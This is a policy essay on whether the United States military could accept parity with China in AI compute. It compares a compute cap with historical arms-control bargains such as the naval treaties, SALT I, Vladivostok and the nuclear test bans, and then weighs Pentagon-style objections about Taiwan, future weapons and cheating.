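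Ding and Dafoe argue that technologies like electricity favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too small to keep up with Britain in most other uses of electricity. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

This argument partly supports American concern about compute, because data centres are part of the industrial base for AI and a cap on a country's total stock would affect the civilian companies that the Pentagon relies on. But that base also includes engineers, electricity, factories and the willingness to reorganise, which a cap would not limit. The slow historical spread of electricity also suggests that an eight-month lead in models gives little advantage to a military that takes years to change how it works.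 If the Pentagon took a year longer than the Chinese army to put a new model to use, the Chinese army would be using a comparable model first.

### The Stimson Center's case against superiority

Some critics think the Pentagon should stop pursuing technological superiority. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in an essay from the Biden years that such superiority is neither decisive nor attainable. Germany had better jets and missiles than the Allies in the Second World War, but lost to larger numbers of troops and weapons. The United States also lost in Afghanistan, despite having far better technology than its enemies.

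The essay also makes Hasik's point that rivals can soon get commercial technology such as AI, whereas secrecy helped the United States keep its lead in nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft for decades. Cheap autonomous weapons are also making numbers more important again, and quality can make up for numbers only up to a point. An essay from Stanford's Hoover Institution similarly describes how quickly rivals can catch up, as the Allies did with Germany's use of tanks, dive bombers and radio.

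The critics are right that a military advantage doesn't guarantee victory, but it can still be worth having. Afghanistan shows that better weapons can't settle a political conflict, though it is much weaker evidence about whether they would help to stop an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. Ding and Dafoe also argue persuasively that an advantage is attainable. Countries that fall behind in a general-purpose technology don't inevitably catch up, because buying the technology is easier than building the industry to exploit it.

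The best reply comes from the Stimson Center's own argument about numbers. Models spread quickly, as distillation and open-weight models have shown, but chips don't. If numbers matter more in future wars, so does the number of AI agents a country's chips can run. Germany's defeat fits this reply, since the Allies won partly by producing more. A lead in compute is therefore partly a lead in quantity, though the Pentagon usually describes it as a lead in quality.

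### What would survive parity?

The United States would keep most of its present military advantage if China had equal compute. Equal compute would not make Chinese submarines quieter, give Chinese pilots combat experience, or take away American satellites, bases, allies or operational data. If both countries were limited to China's end-of-2025 level of compute, the United States would still have about two million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that, or 20,000, is some 200 times the rough estimate for GenAI.mil.

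Under compute parity, the American lead in AI models would probably shrink from about eight months to a few, or disappear. The United States could keep some of it through better researchers, secrecy or faster adoption. But in the model Tadepalli uses, cutting American research compute to a seventh would slow software progress to about 42% of its former speed. A cap high enough to let China catch up without an American cut would avoid that loss, though China would gain more.

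An equal cap on compute would eliminate the United States' advantage in the number of agents it could run, except for any advantage it gained through greater efficiency. That loss would matter little in a war like the one with Iran, but it could matter a great deal in a long war in which agents designed weapons, ran factories and directed large fleets of drones. Codebreaking and cyber operations may also need far more compute than targeting does. The cap would therefore take away little of what American forces can do now, but much more of what the Pentagon hopes they will be able to do later.

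## When has the United States accepted parity or equal limits before?

The United States has accepted equal limits several times, usually while keeping the right to build better weapons within them. In 1922 it agreed to match Britain in battleships. In 1972 it let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than it had, and in 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings. It gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and all nuclear tests in the 1990s. American officers objected to many of these limits. Presidents overruled them in some cases and in others promised them new weapons, laboratories or supercomputers.

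### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large battleships, and none of them wanted to keep paying for them. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building at once and scrap many of their existing ships. The resulting treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3 (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The same ratio applied to aircraft carriers. France and Italy accepted lower limits.

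The United States gave up little by accepting parity with Britain, which had long had the world's largest navy and was the one giving up a lead. The United States might have overtaken Britain by finishing every ship it had planned, but Congress was unlikely to pay for that. Japan was the more likely enemy in the Pacific, and Hughes insisted on a five-to-three American lead over it. An equal compute cap with China would be more like allowing Japan as many battleships as the United States, which Hughes refused to do, than like the deal with Britain.

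The Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy secretary, thought Hughes had given away too much. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991), the board wanted a navy as large as Britain's and twice as large as Japan's. It proposed limiting the two largest fleets to a million tons each. Hughes chose a limit about half as high, and the board's protests did not change it. He took his naval advice from the assistant navy secretary and from Captain William Pratt, a board member who sympathised with his aims.

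It also objected to Hughes's promise, made to win Japan's consent, that the United States would not build new bases or fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or most of its other Pacific islands. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) argues that this promise mattered far more than the ratio. Guam is 3,300 miles from Hawaii. Without a defended base there, the American fleet would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, whatever its size, and Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines in about two weeks. The five-to-three lead in battleships therefore gave the United States no advantage in the western Pacific, where it was most likely to need one.

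The treaty limited the quality of ships as well as their number. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the three largest navies could make almost no changes to the side armour or main guns of their existing ships. But the negotiators put no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the navies soon began to compete by building those instead.

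### Cruisers and the "yardstick"

Cruisers are smaller and faster than battleships, and navies used them to scout and to protect or attack shipping. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies promptly started building them to exactly that size. According to Braisted, by 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had started only two of the eight that Congress had authorised.

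The three governments met in Geneva that summer to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, but failed. The Americans proposed at most 300,000 tons each for themselves and the British. The British had long trade routes to patrol and wanted at least seventy cruisers, totalling about 600,000 tons. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading expert on arms limits, said he was "entirely outraged". By early 1929 the United States had built, begun or authorised 23 of the large cruisers.

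Part of the problem was that the two navies wanted different ships. The Americans, who had few overseas bases, wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns and long range, while the British wanted many smaller ones with 6-inch guns. In 1929 the negotiators tried to compare these using a "yardstick", a formula that adjusted each ship's tonnage for its age and guns. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because it fired faster. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60% of a new one, while the General Board put it at 50%.

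The board distrusted the yardstick because its result depended on values that somebody had to choose. The Americans also kept their values secret from the British. According to Henry Stimson, then secretary of state, Jones himself once called the yardstick camouflage. H100-equivalents are the same kind of yardstick. They leave out a chip's memory, and each country would have reason to argue for the formula that favoured its own chips.

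At the London conference of 1930, the three powers agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States accepted 18 large cruisers, three fewer than the General Board wanted, and a higher ratio for Japan in smaller ships. Pratt, by then an admiral and commander of the fleet, was again a sympathetic adviser to Stimson. He accepted the higher Japanese ratio because he calculated that Congress would not pay for enough ships to maintain the old one by 1936. Every member of the General Board testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it.

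### More launchers for Moscow

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. The two governments began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and in May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements known as SALT I. A treaty on missile defences limited both sides equally, to two sites with 100 interceptors each. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for five years.

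The freeze left the Soviet Union well ahead. The table takes its submarine figures from the agreement and its silo figures from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, built or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed, if older launchers were scrapped in exchange | 710 | 950 |

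The Soviet total was 38% higher, but the agreement didn't count bombers, of which the United States had more. It also didn't limit the number or accuracy of warheads, and it expressly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. This mattered because the United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs.

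James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, later explained the bargain to President Gerald Ford's National Security Council by saying that in 1972 "U.S. technology offset grosser Soviet numerical advantages". His remark appears in the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history.

American planners had also made the gap wider than it needed to be. Luttwak (1976) pointed out in *The Missing Dimension of U.S. Defense Policy* that the Air Force had been removing its oldest Minuteman missiles to make room for new ones, while the Soviet Union added new missiles and kept the old. The Air Force cared about quality and saw little value in outdated weapons. But SALT I froze existing numbers, so the United States received no credit for weapons it had retired, while the Soviet Union could exchange its old launchers for new ones on submarines. A compute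 freeze could similarly disadvantage a country that had discarded its old chips if the other had kept its own running.

### Laird's price

Nixon thought he had given up little. In a White House conversation recorded in June 1972 and published by the Office of the Historian as *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers*, he admitted that on offensive weapons "we have no cards to play with". The United States had no new land-based missile under way, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a crash programme for submarines, and Congress would never have raised the defence budget by $20 billion to catch up. Nixon concluded that the agreement prevented nothing Congress would have paid for. He took the same view of missile defence, which had survived in the Senate by a single vote.

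In early June Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund a new missile submarine, which later became Trident, and other offensive weapons. He also wanted the B-1 bomber. Nixon agreed with him about the weapons but found the threat "too belligerent". He feared that it would provoke senators who disliked defence spending, or encourage others to delay SALT until they had seen the budget. He wanted to argue for the treaty and the weapons separately.

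The administration had protected the submarine from the start. In an earlier conversation, also published by the Office of the Historian, the national security adviser Henry Kissinger told Nixon and Laird that any agreement had to preserve it. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points from that May, stated more bluntly that the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting MIRVs, which the United States was deploying, or the submarine, which it could still build.

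The promise of new weapons helped to win over the Joint Chiefs. Admiral Thomas Moorer, then their chairman, recalled in *The United States and SALT* (1979) that the imbalance had worried him deeply. He supported the agreement because Nixon had promised to modernise American forces, including Trident, the B-1, cruise missiles and a new land-based missile called the MX. But President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and the first Trident submarine did not enter service until 1981. Later presidents and Congresses decide whether to fund the weapons a president promises in order to get a treaty approved.

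The bargain also annoyed some supporters of arms control. One senator complained in a speech in the Congressional Record that the Senate was taking up SALT just after passing a military bill that continued the build-up. The senator believed that agreements had too often accelerated the arms race in areas they did not cover.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets, objected for the opposite reason. He thought the unequal numbers set a bad precedent, and he persuaded Congress to attach an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The amendment didn't change SALT I and, as a request, had limited legal force. But it was politically hard to ignore, because the next agreement would be a treaty and need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Nixon even let Jackson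 choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks.

Jackson's amendment set equality as the minimum the Senate would accept. Equality is an improvement for a country that is behind. The same standard applied to AI chips today would allow the United States to accept parity with China, but would give senators no reason to want it.

### What counts as equal?

Equality in weapons proved hard to define in the next round of talks. Kissinger asked his colleagues whether they meant equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or an equal ability to strike first, to retaliate, or to destroy the other country. The official American aim was "essential equivalence", meaning that the two forces should be about equal overall even if their parts differed.

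Schlesinger cared most about throw weight, the total load that a missile can carry. Soviet missiles were much larger than American ones. Their size had mattered less while they were inaccurate and carried one warhead each, but in August 1973 the Soviet Union first tested a missile with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). Schlesinger feared that even if both sides had equal numbers of launchers, a few hundred large, accurate missiles with several warheads each could destroy nearly all of the American Minuteman missiles in their silos.

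The arithmetic was on his side. Kennedy (1978), in *The Quantitative Balance*, an Army War College study, discusses a common formula for a warhead's ability to destroy a silo:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the explosive yield in megatons. CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius of the circle in which half of the warheads would land. Doubling the yield raises K by only 59%, but halving the CEP quadruples it. The physicist Kosta Tsipis calculated that an attacker needed a total K of about 54,000 for a 90% probability of destroying the American silos. Soviet missiles had a total of about 3,900 in 1974. To close that gap, the Soviet Union could have built 14 times as many missiles, which the 1972 limits ruled out, or made its existing missiles about 3.7 times as accurate, which the limits allowed.

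Kennedy warned against taking such figures too seriously. The formula breaks down when accuracy is very high. Some missiles also fail, and debris from one explosion can knock later warheads off course. No country had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once, so nobody knew how well an attack would work. The study concluded that either side could change its forces in many ways without upsetting their essential equivalence. If that was right, exact equality mattered less than Schlesinger feared, because neither government could be confident enough in a small advantage to start a war.

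### The MIRV freeze that failed

The United States could have tried harder to keep the Soviet Union from acquiring MIRVs by limiting its own. In spring 1973 Kissinger favoured a ban on putting more of them on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with 350 land-based missiles carrying MIRVs and the Soviet Union with none. The Pentagon opposed a wider freeze because it would have stopped Trident. It also objected to any MIRV deal made before the Soviet Union had accepted equal numbers of launchers. After the Soviet Union successfully tested MIRVs that August, it had no reason to agree to a freeze that would keep it behind.

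Some critics had predicted this. One of them, in a paper republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), warned that the greatest threat after SALT I would come from the normal improvements everyone expected in Soviet forces. By leaving quality unrestricted, the United States had kept its lead in 1972 but had also allowed the Soviet Union to catch up. Because Soviet missiles were larger, the same technology would improve them more.

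### Equal but high

By 1973 the Pentagon had decided that equal limits on launchers were worth having even if the limits were high. Moorer told Kissinger that equal totals were much more important than low ones, "even at the 2500 level". Kissinger was less concerned about numbers. In October 1974 Brezhnev offered limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Kissinger told Ford that the extra 200 would give Moscow no meaningful advantage, but that the political reaction at home to unequal limits would be bad enough to justify insisting on equality.

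At Vladivostok that November, Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 2,400 launchers, counting bombers this time. Up to 1,320 of them could be missiles with MIRVs. The United States was planning to have only 1,976 launchers, so the overall ceiling was about 21% above its plans and didn't require it to cut them.

Throw weight remained unlimited, but Schlesinger was satisfied. The agreement left the United States free to build Trident, the B-1 and the MX, and he told Ford that it did not allow the Soviet Union "to outclass us". *Outlasting SALT II and Preparing for SALT III* (Hoehn, 1979), a RAND study for the Air Force, described the Vladivostok limits as "equal (but high)". They were too high to protect the Minuteman missiles, so the United States would still need new weapons for that. The ceilings became the basis of the SALT II treaty, which Carter signed in 1979 but the Senate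 never approved.

### Competing under parity

The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after they reached nuclear parity, although many theorists of the time thought parity should have ended the race. They reasoned that more or better weapons would make no difference if each country could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. The political scientist Brendan Green explains the continued competition in *The Revolution that Failed*. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, he argues that the stalemate was more fragile than it looked, and that an advantage could strengthen deterrence, give a government more leverage in a crisis, reassure its allies and strain its opponent's resources.

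Green and another political scientist, Austin Long, have also studied how the United States used its technology. Missile submarines were supposed to guarantee that each side could retaliate, because the other side could not find them. But American submarines often followed Soviet ones, helped by listening devices on the sea floor. The United States also worked on finding mobile missiles on land. Counts of launchers did not reflect these efforts. If Green and Long are right, Washington formally accepted parity while working to undermine the Soviet ability to retaliate, which parity was supposed to secure.

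In interviews described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet officials recalled feeling insecure even when they had more land-based missiles than the United States. They thought the Americans were preparing to strike first. These accounts support Green's view that numbers alone did not determine the strategic balance, though memories of fears from decades earlier are not always reliable.

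In the *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution that Failed*, Scott Sagan wants explanations of the competition to pay more attention to the interests of military organisations, and Jayita Sarkar to the defence industry. Laird's demands fit either a strategic or an organisational explanation. He may have wanted Trident because the balance was delicate, or because the Navy wanted submarines and he needed its support. If strategy drives the competition, officials will need some assurance that a new treaty won't lose them an important advantage, but if organisations drive it, money and new programmes might be enough to win their support.

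### Fewer tests, better laboratories

Nuclear test bans offer the clearest examples of safeguards, the promises presidents make to the military in return for its support of a treaty. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban applied equally to every country that joined, and underground tests remained legal.

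The Joint Chiefs feared that the Soviet Union would catch up under the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty or secretly prepare new tests. Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told senators that the ban would hold back work on missile defences. The chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better ways to detect Soviet violations. Kennedy accepted all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

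The chiefs got most of what they asked for. The United States carried out far more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its main purposes, but it did little to slow the development of new warheads.

A complete ban was harder to agree to, because it would close the loophole that had made the first ban acceptable. The United States conducted its last underground test of the Cold War era in September 1992, after Congress voted for a moratorium. In 1995 President Bill Clinton decided to seek a treaty that would ban every nuclear explosion, however small. The weapons laboratories then had to find another way to tell whether ageing bombs would still work.

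Their answer was the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Scientists would inspect old weapons, do experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and use the results to build detailed computer simulations of a bomb going off. A bomb's materials often age unevenly, so scientists needed three-dimensional simulations, which were too demanding for their existing computers. The government paid for a series of much faster ones. The first, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first computer to do more than a trillion calculations a second.

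Clinton made this programme the first of six safeguards. He also promised to keep the laboratories modern, to stay ready to resume testing, to improve monitoring and intelligence, and to consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on these terms, and the United States signed it in 1996.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, mostly along party lines. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that nobody yet knew whether simulations could replace real explosions. The directors of the weapons laboratories expected the simulation programme to work but could not guarantee it. Six former defence secretaries wrote to the Senate to oppose the treaty. Two of them, Laird and Schlesinger, had accepted limits on missiles in the 1970s. Those limits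 had allowed the United States to keep improving its weapons, while the test ban would have made it much harder to develop new warheads and be confident that they worked.

The computers worked better than the treaty's opponents had feared. For more than two decades after the vote, the laboratories reported each year that the weapons did not need testing. The safeguards failed politically, though, because the treaty's supporters had to persuade two-thirds of the Senate as well as the generals, and many senators didn't want to rely on unproven technology.

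### Does the pattern hold?

SALT I and the 1963 test ban suggest that the American military accepts equal or even unfavourable numbers when it remains free to improve its weapons. The defeat of the comprehensive test ban, at least in the Senate, fits this pattern because the treaty would have blocked one of the main ways to improve those weapons.

The naval treaties fit less well, because they limited the size, guns and armour of ships, and the admirals never accepted them. Hughes and Stimson got their way because the president supported them, the public wanted to spend less, and one respected officer was willing to give them the advice they wanted. The Pentagon didn't always want to leave quality unrestricted, either. In the 1970s it pushed hard for limits on Soviet throw weight, while Laird told Nixon not to discuss limits on MIRVs. More accurately, officials wanted to limit the other side's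 strengths and leave their own alone.

President Nixon's decision on biological weapons is the best counterexample. In November 1969 he announced that the United States would never use them and would destroy its stocks. The American programme was advanced, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to fight with such weapons, but Nixon allowed only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The limit was unilateral, since Moscow had promised nothing in return, and the United States gave up both quantity and quality in a weapon where it may well have been ahead.

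But the United States could easily give up an advantage in biological weapons because its military superiority did not depend on it. Biological weapons are slow and hard to control, and they can infect the army that releases them. Nixon reportedly reasoned that the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Laird, who demanded a lot in return for supporting SALT three years later, had asked for the review that led to the decision and supported giving up the weapons.

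Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention have made later officials more cautious. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. It banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published before a 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, uses this case to argue against any binding agreement on AI. It also cites Japan's decision in 1934 to leave the naval treaties, after which the other navies had to recover from years of building ships to fit the treaties' limits.

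The Japanese example is the stronger of the two. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty, and the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed, so the treaty was only one reason its navy was unprepared. Soviet cheating on biological weapons came as a surprise, and it shows how weak a ban is without inspections. Both cases are better arguments for checking an agreement carefully than for refusing every agreement.

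The biological weapons decision suggests that the United States has accepted equal limits on things that it was not far ahead in, did not expect to buy, or did not need. In 1922 it was catching up with Britain. In 1972 it was behind in launchers, and in 1974 it accepted a ceiling well above its own plans. The comprehensive test ban comes closest to an exception, since the United States had carried out more tests than any other country. But a ban would have preserved that advantage by preventing countries that had tested less from catching up.

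### Why a compute cap fits badly

The American lead in compute is about 7 to 1, private companies are paying to increase it, and the Pentagon expects to need it, so an equal cap would not meet any part of that rule. Nixon could tell Republican leaders that SALT gave up nothing Congress would have funded, but a president who agreed to an equal cap at China's present level would have to explain why American companies should switch off 86% of their chips.

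A compute ceiling slightly above the American level would be easier to defend, as the high ceiling of 1974 was, because it would require no American cuts at first. But when Ford accepted equal ceilings, he was recognising an existing parity, since the Soviet Union already had more launchers than the United States. China would have to increase its compute sevenfold to reach an equal cap, so the cap would create a parity that does not yet exist.

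Compute parity would also make it harder to compensate the military. Much of what American forces gained in return for earlier limits, or kept outside them, depended on computers. MIRVs and cruise missiles needed small onboard computers for guidance. According to the OSD Historical Office, a system called Command Data Buffer let the Air Force retarget Minuteman missiles quickly and remotely in the 1970s. That made each missile more useful without adding launchers. In the 1990s, Clinton offered the weapons laboratories supercomputers in exchange for giving up nuclear tests.

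Those supercomputers now use chips that a compute cap might count. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AMD chips and would count as roughly as many H100-equivalents. ASCI Red would count for almost nothing, because a single H100 can do the high-precision calculations that weapons scientists need at least 30 times as fast as ASCI Red could.

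Negotiators could manage this conflict by exempting El Capitan, which would use only about 2% of an equal cap set at China's end-of-2025 level of roughly two million H100-equivalents. They would have to make sure that nobody trained AI models on it, since its chips can also do that. It would be harder to find something else to offer the Joint Chiefs in return for their support. If they asked for better AI, faster weapons design or more detailed simulations, as their predecessors might have done, the government would need compute to provide them.

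Even so, a compute cap would still let the United States compete on some kinds of quality. American engineers could write better algorithms, design chips that do more than their rated speed suggests, or collect better data, much as naval designers in the 1920s tried to fit the best possible cruiser into 10,000 tons. The R Street Institute objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. That is a good argument against limiting parameters, but a compute cap would count chips. H100-equivalents are about as crude a measure as tonnage, which the naval powers managed to agree on.

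The Pentagon could also seek compensation that needs little compute, such as submarines, satellites, interceptors or more reliable access to the remaining chips. In return for supporting SALT, Laird asked mostly for submarines and bombers, but these were replacements for weapons the Pentagon already understood. Defence officials now expect AI to improve almost every weapon they might ask for, so they would want to know how much compute came with each one.

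## Why would the Pentagon object to compute parity?

No American defence official appears to have said publicly whether the United States could accept equal compute with China. Neither government has proposed an equal cap, so nobody in the Pentagon has had to take a position on one.

The US and Chinese governments discuss AI, but not compute parity. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced discussions on keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent counted among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Udinmwen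 (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nobody has explained how the agreement will work.

The nearest thing to an official position is Emil Michael's promise of a "decisive and overwhelming advantage" in every domain of warfare. It suggests that the Pentagon would object to parity, but leaves out most of the reasons. The full case has to come from several places:

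| Argument against parity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| China would be stronger overall around Taiwan | Inference from doctrine, using facts that serving officials have published |
| A cap would limit weapons that nobody has invented yet | Think tanks, and inference from Hegseth's AI strategy |
| The United States would obey the cap and China would cheat | Think tanks and a former official |
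| Beijing will bargain seriously only if it is falling further behind | A former official |
| Allies would lose confidence in American protection | Inference from doctrine, and a former CIA analyst's remarks about Japan |

### The balance around Taiwan

Equal compute would not reduce China's other advantages, such as its larger numbers. If the United States lost part of the technological edge that offsets them, it could become weaker than China overall in the place where a war is most likely.

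China's navy has more ships than the US Navy. The US Navy had 296 ships in September 2024 and planned to have 294 in 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization*. An older edition quotes the Pentagon's count of more than 370 Chinese ships and its forecast of 435 by 2030. If the US plan and the Pentagon's forecast both hold, China will have about one and a half times as many ships as the US in 2030.

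The Department of Defense's latest assessment of China's military is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, complains that it contains almost nothing on the size of the Chinese navy, though it reveals that China wants nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three. The Pentagon thinks Chinese missile strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland and, in large enough numbers, seriously disrupt American operations. It also says that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

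China could probably replace its losses faster, too. In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?*, the former CIA analyst John Culver judges that China would almost certainly have the advantage in a war decided by who ran out of munitions first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) describes the American arsenal as too depleted to deter an attack on Taiwan. A Washington consultancy has found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

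Chips are one of the few things the Pentagon thinks China is short of. The Department of Defense reports that a lack of high-performance AI chips was still holding back China's AI industry in 2024. Chinese companies were stockpiling chips, using weaker ones more efficiently and buying others through intermediaries. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to obtain about two million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In May 2024 Beijing put another $47.5 billion into its semiconductor industry. A treaty that let China catch up would end a shortage that Beijing is spending heavily to overcome.

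The best reply is that the overall balance is less bad than these figures suggest, and that compute currently has little to do with it. Michael O'Hanlon, another of the Brookings experts, thinks China is "not even close to parity" in the wider military competition. He points out that the American navy has about twice the tonnage of China's. It has 296 ships to China's 370, so the average American ship is about two and a half times as large. All three experts consider the United States well ahead in submarines, and Bruce Jones thinks it is also well ahead in space. Culver also notes that Xi has dismissed at least 53% of China's three- and four-star officers since 2024, which probably weakened its command.

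None of the three lists computing power or AI among the American advantages. O'Hanlon rates China as equal or nearly equal in most digital capabilities. If he is right, a 7 to 1 lead in compute hasn't yet given the United States much of a military advantage. More chips also wouldn't refill its missile stocks.

It is also not entirely clear how much superiority the Pentagon needs. In the preface to its China report, it denies wanting to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" and promises to sustain a balance of power. This is close to the position of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint and wants Washington to accept "the logic of balance over dominance in many areas". But in the same preface the Pentagon calls for American forces so strong that nobody considers attacking, and its AI strategy is much less modest.

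The remaining argument concerns the 2030s. Almost half of America's roughly 50 attack submarines belong to the Los Angeles class, the newest of which entered service in 1996. China has three large new submarine yards, and Culver expects its latest designs to approach American standards. If the US undersea lead shrinks and planners are counting on an AI advantage to make up for it, parity would remove that advantage. This argument is much stronger against a permanent cap than against one lasting a few years.

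### Limits on weapons nobody has invented

Planners understand what a limit on missiles takes away. In 1972 the Pentagon could compare the proposed limits with its own plans and see that they wouldn't stop the Trident submarine program. It couldn't do this for a compute cap, because nobody knows what AI will make possible in ten years. The Pentagon would have to agree to the cap without knowing whether it would deprive the Navy of a model that finds very quiet submarines or have no important effect.

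No serving official has made this argument about a cap, but it follows from Hegseth's memorandum, in which computing supports everything from campaign planning to the design of new weapons. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire similarly thinks that commitment is probably "a class of one", and that neither country would willingly give up the military advantages of AI in anything else. The November agreement on human involvement seems to cover more than nuclear weapons, but a country can keep a human involved and still use AI.

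Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole idea of treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that ceilings won't work on chip time, models, engineers or electricity. (By their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article.)

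This argument works well against a treaty on how people use AI, but less well against a cap on chips, which are physical objects. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which would require American officials to know roughly how many chips there are and where they go. If officials can track chips for export controls, they can do some of the same tracking for a treaty.

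Because compute is general-purpose, a cap would limit China's unknown future weapons as well as America's. The Department of Defense writes that Chinese leaders expect AI to be critical to the next revolution in military affairs. Unlike a limit on bombers, a cap on compute would also let a government move what it had to whatever turned out to matter. If a new kind of sonar needed 100,000 chips, the United States could take them from online advertising.

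Even so, this is probably the hardest of the five arguments to answer. Both sides face the same uncertainty, but the United States has seven times as much compute and expects to benefit more from whatever comes next. Negotiators could exempt every weapon the Pentagon has thought of, but that would not reassure it about weapons it hasn't thought of yet. They could give it a chance to reconsider by setting a time limit on the agreement, like the five-year limit on the SALT I missile freeze.

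### Who would cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg expect American regulators and courts to enforce a treaty against American companies, and the Chinese Communist Party to prevent its enforcement in China. They believe Beijing favours AI arms control for this reason, and because slowing the leader helps whoever is behind. The R Street Institute similarly argues that an agreement constrains the parties that honour it, which gives the others an advantage.

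Dodge and Hochberg's evidence is partly historical. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and the Soviet Union broke several arms control agreements. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme supplied countries with civilian nuclear technology that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. They also cite leaks in today's export controls. In 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with Nvidia chips were going.

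McGuire also considers China's record on arms control poor and thinks an AI agreement would currently be impossible to verify. But he describes Chinese officials as extremely sceptical of arms control, which is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that they strongly prefer it. A government that planned to sign anything and then cheat would have little reason to be so sceptical. China may like broad declarations and dislike specific limits, in which case its willingness to accept inspections would be a useful test.

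How much China could gain by cheating depends on the scale. As a rough guide, the earlier formula for the lag between a leader and a follower can be applied to a cap, under which each side's compute stays fixed and algorithms improve sixfold a year:

| Agreed US-to-China ratio | Nobody cheats | China secretly has 10% more | China secretly has twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | US ahead by 13 months | US ahead by 12 months | US ahead by 8 months |
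| 2 to 1 | US ahead by 5 months | US ahead by 4 months | Equal |
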